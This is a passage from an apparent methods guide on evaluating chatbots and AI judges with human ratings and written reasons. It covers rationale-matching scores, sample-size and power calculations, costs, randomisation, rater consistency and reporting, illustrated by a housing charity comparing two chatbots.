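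| Form of the reasons | Free text | Lists of specific complaints |
| Source of the data | About 6,800 pairs on general topics | HelpSteer3, with about 40,000 pairs that include science and coding |
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Two Qwen3 models |

The first difference probably matters a lot. Training a model to reproduce a justification corrects it on every word, including the evaluator's phrasing, and the verdict is only a small part of the text. When a model is trained with rewards instead, it can phrase a point however it likes, but it gets no reward if the verdict is wrong.

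The 2026 experiment shows that when a judge writes reasons, rewarding the ones that match people's is better than ignoring the reasons. It doesn't show whether writing reasons is better than giving only a verdict, which the 2024 experiment tested.

The starting model may also have contributed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues failed to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write a critique before scoring an answer, but succeeded with a related model that already reasoned before responding. Without training on human justifications, the resulting judge beat their best ordinary reward models, scoring 84.2 against 82.4 on RM-Bench and 75.1 against 73.7 on JudgeBench. It also needed more than 100 times as much computing for each judgement, which would make it expensive to use for training a chatbot.

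No one has yet trained the same model on the same data both ways, so we can't tell how much of the 2026 improvement came from the reward and how much from the cleaner reasons or the larger dataset.

### Good reasons that earn nothing

Rationale consistency treats the human list as complete, but HelpSteer3's evaluators had at most 50 words to justify a preference. Suppose they complained about the tenant's deadline and the hint about damage, and an AI judge adds that the answer should have said when the 30 days begin. The addition is correct and useful, but it doesn't raise the judge's score. Since each judge can give only five reasons, one that noticed more than people did could score lower than one that noticed less.

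The only penalty for giving false reasons is the space they take up. A judge that matches both human complaints and then adds three invented ones still scores 2 out of 2. The training reward has the same gap, since nothing the judge writes after its last matching reason affects it.

The human reasons can also be questionable. In one case, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response suggested that the user meant the politician Geoffrey Howe, who might have called himself "mesmerized". The human evaluators faulted the response for not refuting the claim about hypnosis. This seems harsh, because the response explained that such a remark would have been a metaphor, not a claim of hypnosis. DeepSeek-R1 praised the explanation and scored 0 out of 3, while GPT-5 made all three of the evaluators' complaints and scored 3 out of 3. On the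 hypnosis complaint, GPT-5 got credit for agreeing with the evaluators, whether or not they were right.

Researchers could correct for much of this by having someone check the AI reasons that match nothing on the human list. For each judge, they could then report the share of human reasons it matched, the number of valid reasons it added and the number of false ones. This would take more work, but it would show whether a judge scored 0.4 because it missed most of the faults or because it found different ones.

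Using AI-written lists instead of human-written ones would be cheaper but could reward judges for mistakes they share. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than they agreed with people (a kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human evaluator disagreed.

As with people, a reason the judge gives may not have decided its verdict, even if it matches the human list. The Qwen team instructed its trained judge to predict which answer human experts would prefer, so the judge may have learned which complaints experts tend to write down. In the advertising example, researchers could test o3-mini's reasons by removing only B's heading about the character limit. If o3-mini then switched to A, the heading had influenced its choice. They could also add the product's name to A and shorten its ads to fit the limit. If it still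 preferred B as often, those two faults probably hadn't decided its verdict, even though its reasons matched the human ones.

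## Planning a study with ratings, reasons or both

Whether to collect ratings, reasons or both depends on what a study is for. Suppose a tenants' charity runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing law and is considering a newer one. Different aims would call for different data:

| Aim | Ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which of the two chatbots people prefer | Hundreds of pairwise preferences, or more | Optional, on a random sample |
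| Find out what is wrong with the new chatbot | Not needed | On a random sample of outputs, with someone to check them |
| Settle how a chatbot should handle a disputed matter | From many people on each output | From people on every side |
| Build a test for AI judges | From several people on every item | On every item, split into atomic reasons |

A ranking depends mainly on the number of votes, and adding a reason to a vote doesn't make it count for more. If the charity were choosing between six chatbots, it would have 15 pairs to compare, and the chance of finding at least one false difference would be far above the usual 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) deals with this by comparing the systems question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

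People might disagree about whether the chatbot should urge tenants to negotiate before it mentions going to court. For a question like this, the charity should ask many people about a few outputs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on the ratings of 123 people who had all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. One simulated model rated conversations as people did, while the other had 30% of its ratings changed at random. The researchers needed 5,000 human ratings to tell the two models apart when they used majority verdicts, but only 1,000 when they used the full spread of opinion, with 100 people judging each conversation.

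Reasons help to show whether people disagree about values or have missed something. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three evaluators compared pairs of research reports. If they gave three different verdicts, or the case seemed ambiguous, an experienced researcher reread it along with their reasons. This is a good way to catch oversights, but in a dispute about values it would only replace the evaluators' opinions with the researcher's.

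A test for AI judges needs people's reasons on every item, because a judge can reach the right verdict while missing the faults that people noticed. Two people should give reasons separately for some items, to show how many of one person's reasons another person would match. Researchers also shouldn't exclude evaluators for disagreeing with the judge, since this would make the judge look better than it is. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice assistants recover from interruptions, instead compared each evaluator with the majority of the others who had judged the same items. It would have excluded anyone who disagreed with that majority unusually often, but nobody did.

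### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose the charity wants to know which chatbot people prefer and whether the new one has any serious faults. It draws a random sample of real questions from tenants, has both chatbots answer each question, and shows each pair of answers to an evaluator without saying which chatbot wrote which.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference the charity wants to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula

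n ≈ (a + b)² / (4 × (p − 0.5)²),

where p is the share of evaluators who prefer the new chatbot, leaving out ties. The value of a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which means that if people liked the chatbots equally, 5% of such studies would wrongly find a winner. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that 80% of studies would detect the difference if p were the true win rate. For a win rate of 55%,

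n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) = 7.84 / 0.01 = 784.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons, so small differences are very expensive to detect:

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and using it in the formula. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 731 comparisons for 90% power. But the pilot's 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number actually needed could be 66 or many thousands. The charity would be safer basing the sample size on the difference that would justify switching, and using the pilot to find problems with the instructions.

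The 784 comparisons are also a minimum, because some judgements will be ties or unusable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the person. Of 972 judgements, the researchers excluded 151 for problems such as failed attention checks, and another 148 were ties. That left 673, or 69%. With similar losses, the charity would have to collect about 1,130 judgements to end up with 784.

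The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. They aren't if each evaluator judges many pairs, because someone who likes long answers will keep voting for the wordier chatbot. If each evaluator judges m pairs, and the correlation between two votes by the same person is r, the charity needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many comparisons. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of only 0.05, it needs 1.95 times as many, or about 1,530. Recruiting more people to judge fewer pairs each would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

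Pandita and colleagues found a similar increase using ratings of social media comments that people had judged in batches of 20. Their simulations needed two to five times as many ratings when they took the batches into account as when they treated every rating as independent. They tried only a few sample sizes, so these multiples are rough.

### How many reasons to collect

Finding faults takes far fewer outputs than ranking. Suppose the new chatbot gives the legal deadline for the wrong country in 3% of its answers, and evaluators always report the error when they see it. The chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen rationales mentions it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

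More generally, if a fault is present in a share f of outputs and evaluators report it a share d of the time, the chance of finding it in n rationales is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ.

The table shows how many rationales give a 95% chance:

| Outputs with the fault | Evaluators always report it | Evaluators report it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

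Assuming that evaluators always report a fault is optimistic. If the charity's evaluators reported only 21% of faults, the share of translation errors that WMT's highlights covered, 100 rationales would have a 47% chance of revealing the wrong deadlines. The charity could estimate d, the share of faults its evaluators report, by planting known faults in some additional answers. If evaluators often miss these faults, giving them access to the law may help more than collecting more rationales.

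An evaluator who is asked only to compare the answers has no reason to mention a wrong deadline that appears in both. The charity should also ask evaluators to name anything wrong with either answer, even if it didn't affect their choice.

### What the reasons cost

Assume that a rating takes one minute and a written reason takes two more. The measured cost of giving reasons varies widely between studies, so the charity should replace these figures with times from its own pilot. At $14 an hour, the rate paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 784 comparisons would cost:

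| Design | Evaluators' time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 13.1 hours | $183 |
| Ratings, with reasons for 100 pairs | 16.4 hours | $230 |
| Ratings, with reasons for all pairs | 39.2 hours | $549 |

Asking for reasons on all 784 pairs triples the cost, while asking for them on only 100 raises it by about a quarter. For the price of the full set of reasons, the charity could collect 2,152 comparisons with reasons on 100 of them, enough to detect a win rate of about 53% instead of 55%. Someone also has to read the reasons, which at a minute each would take 13 hours for the full set and less than two for the sample.

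Collecting all 784 reasons would still make sense if a rare fault could do great harm. The charity would then have a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 0.4% of answers, compared with 33% if it collected 100 reasons, assuming evaluators always reported the fault.

Highlights may be a cheaper way to cover every output. *ER-Test* paid online workers $0.25 for a label and $0.35, or 40% more, for a label with highlighted words. The researchers based these rates on rough estimates of how long each task would take.

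### Choosing the sample at random

The 95% chance of finding the wrong deadlines holds only if every output is equally likely to be in the sample. Suppose the charity sorts its questions by topic and collects reasons for the first 100, which all concern deposits. If the new chatbot gets deadlines wrong only when tenants ask about eviction, those reasons can't reveal the error. Optional comments wouldn't be a random sample either.

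Asking for reasons only when the old chatbot wins would also mislead the charity. It would collect complaints about the new chatbot efficiently, but it would miss faults in the answers people preferred. If the new chatbot gives wrong deadlines in friendly, confident answers, people may prefer those answers. The charity can collect extra reasons for comparisons the new chatbot loses, but it should exclude them from any estimate of how common a fault is.

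### Testing whether the request changes the ratings

Asking for reasons can change the ratings the charity wants to explain. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 students looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. The researchers randomly assigned some students to write why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others to write about their degree and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home. Twenty of the 21 students who wrote about their plans chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who wrote about the posters.

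About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. This partly answers an objection to Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment, that people who disagree with expert tasters aren't necessarily wrong, because the standard here was the students' own later satisfaction. But the poster experiment was small, and choosing a poster depends more on taste than choosing between two legal answers does.

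People who had to describe or explain their thinking during other kinds of task performed better than people who worked in silence, according to *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Saying their thoughts aloud without explaining them made no measurable difference to people's performance, although it tended to slow them down. The charity therefore can't assume that asking for reasons won't change its ratings, or predict the direction of any change.

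To find out, the charity could randomly assign evaluators either to rate only or to rate and give reasons, and give both groups random selections from the same questions. It should randomise people, not just pairs, because evaluators who expect to explain some choices may prepare reasons for all of them.

Comparing the two groups' win rates takes more data than testing one win rate against 50%, because both figures are uncertain. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 independent observations per group, again at 5% significance and 80% power. Distinguishing 50% from 55% would take about 1,560 per group, or roughly four times the charity's whole study.

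With 100 comparisons in the group that gives reasons and 684 in the other, the charity could reliably detect only shifts of about 15 percentage points or more. With 392 in each, it could detect shifts of about 10 points or more, but the cost would rise from $230 to $366. If it can't afford a useful test, it should at least report the two win rates separately and base the ranking on the larger group.

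Another option is to let evaluators finish and save all their ratings, then ask them to explain a few chosen at random. The request can't affect the ratings because evaluators don't know about it until they have finished. But they would have to reread the answers, and they might simply defend their choices. This method also works only once with the same evaluators.

Other questions in a study can change the reasons people give. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some annotators first gave a short account of personal experience. This changed the grounds they cited for their judgements but didn't make them more tentative. They committed to a single interpretation in 70.8% of their rationales, compared with 64.2% in the control group. Because evaluators' confidence wouldn't have revealed this effect, the charity should put any background questions to everyone in the same order.

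### Repeating some of the ratings

Ratings may also vary because the same person doesn't always judge a pair the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. They could also choose "about the same", so they didn't necessarily reverse their preference in the other 24 pairs.

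The researchers compared this consistency with the accuracy of their reward model, which predicted people's "much better" choices 72.8% of the time. They describe this as approaching the 73.9% consistency. But a model could do considerably better than that. Suppose each person has a stable preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. Two of their reports will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

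0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A judge that always knew the stable preference would match a single report 80% of the time, not 68%. By the same reasoning, if consistency were 73.9%, the judge would match about 85% of the time.

Inconsistent choices also make differences between systems look smaller. If evaluators report their preference correctly 80% of the time, a true win rate of 58.3% will look like 55%. Detecting that difference takes 784 comparisons, compared with about 282 if evaluators were perfectly consistent.

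The charity could ask its evaluators to judge 100 pairs again a few days later, with the answers' positions swapped. The repeats would take less than two hours of their time and measure consistency to within about nine percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few people did most of them. Without the swap, someone who always picks the answer on the left would look perfectly consistent.

Repeat ratings are especially useful for disputed matters. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies people's preferences about how robots should act, had every participant judge the same 20 scenarios more than once to separate careless answers from real differences in preference. If people disagree with one another but each gives the same answers again, the disagreement is probably real. If their own answers also change, the question may be unclear or they may have no settled view.

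### Reporting the study

Suppose 431 of the evaluators' 784 choices favour the new chatbot. The charity should report a win rate of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.5% to 58.5%. If only 400 had favoured it, the interval would run from 47.5% to 54.5%, and the charity couldn't say which chatbot people prefer or conclude that they like both equally.

Suppose also that three of the 100 rationales mention a deadline from the wrong country, and a lawyer confirms all three. The charity now knows that the chatbot people prefer has a serious fault. It doesn't know how common the fault is, because three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. To measure the rate, someone would have to check the deadlines in a larger random sample of answers.

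Most published studies leave out information that readers need to judge such results. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in language research from 2018 to 2025. Only 34% of the tasks came with the guidelines annotators followed, and 19% with details of the annotators' training. Studies that evaluated AI models reported less than studies that built datasets.

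Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers by hand. They found that 29% reported pay and none used a power calculation to choose its sample size. The median sample was 170. If these were independent pairwise comparisons, a study of that size could reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more.

For the charity's study, a complete report would include:

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The instructions, rating options and request for reasons, word for word |
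| Order | Which answer appeared on which side, whether the rating came before the reason, and when evaluators learned they would have to explain it |
| Sample | How the charity chose the questions, evaluators and pairs for explanation, and the calculation behind each number |
| Exclusions | The rules, when the charity set them, and how many people and judgements it removed from each group |
| Time | Median time per rating and per reason, and how many people left each group early |
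| Pay | The rate, and whether it was the same for both groups |
| Agreement on verdicts | Raw agreement and kappa for pairs judged by two people, and the share of repeated choices that stayed the same |
| Agreement on reasons | How many of one evaluator's atomic reasons a second evaluator also gave, and kappa between the people who sorted reasons into themes |

To report agreement between evaluators, the charity needs to plan for at least two people to judge the same pairs. Having a second evaluator rate and explain each of the 100 sampled pairs would take another five hours and cost $70.

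Researchers should also decide which evaluators to exclude before they know which chatbot wrote which answer, so that they can't drop people because of how they voted. In *CWF* (2026), which compared six systems for writing popular science, the researchers removed incomplete, implausibly fast or inconsistent questionnaires before looking at which system was which. They kept 540 of 585 and reported both numbers.
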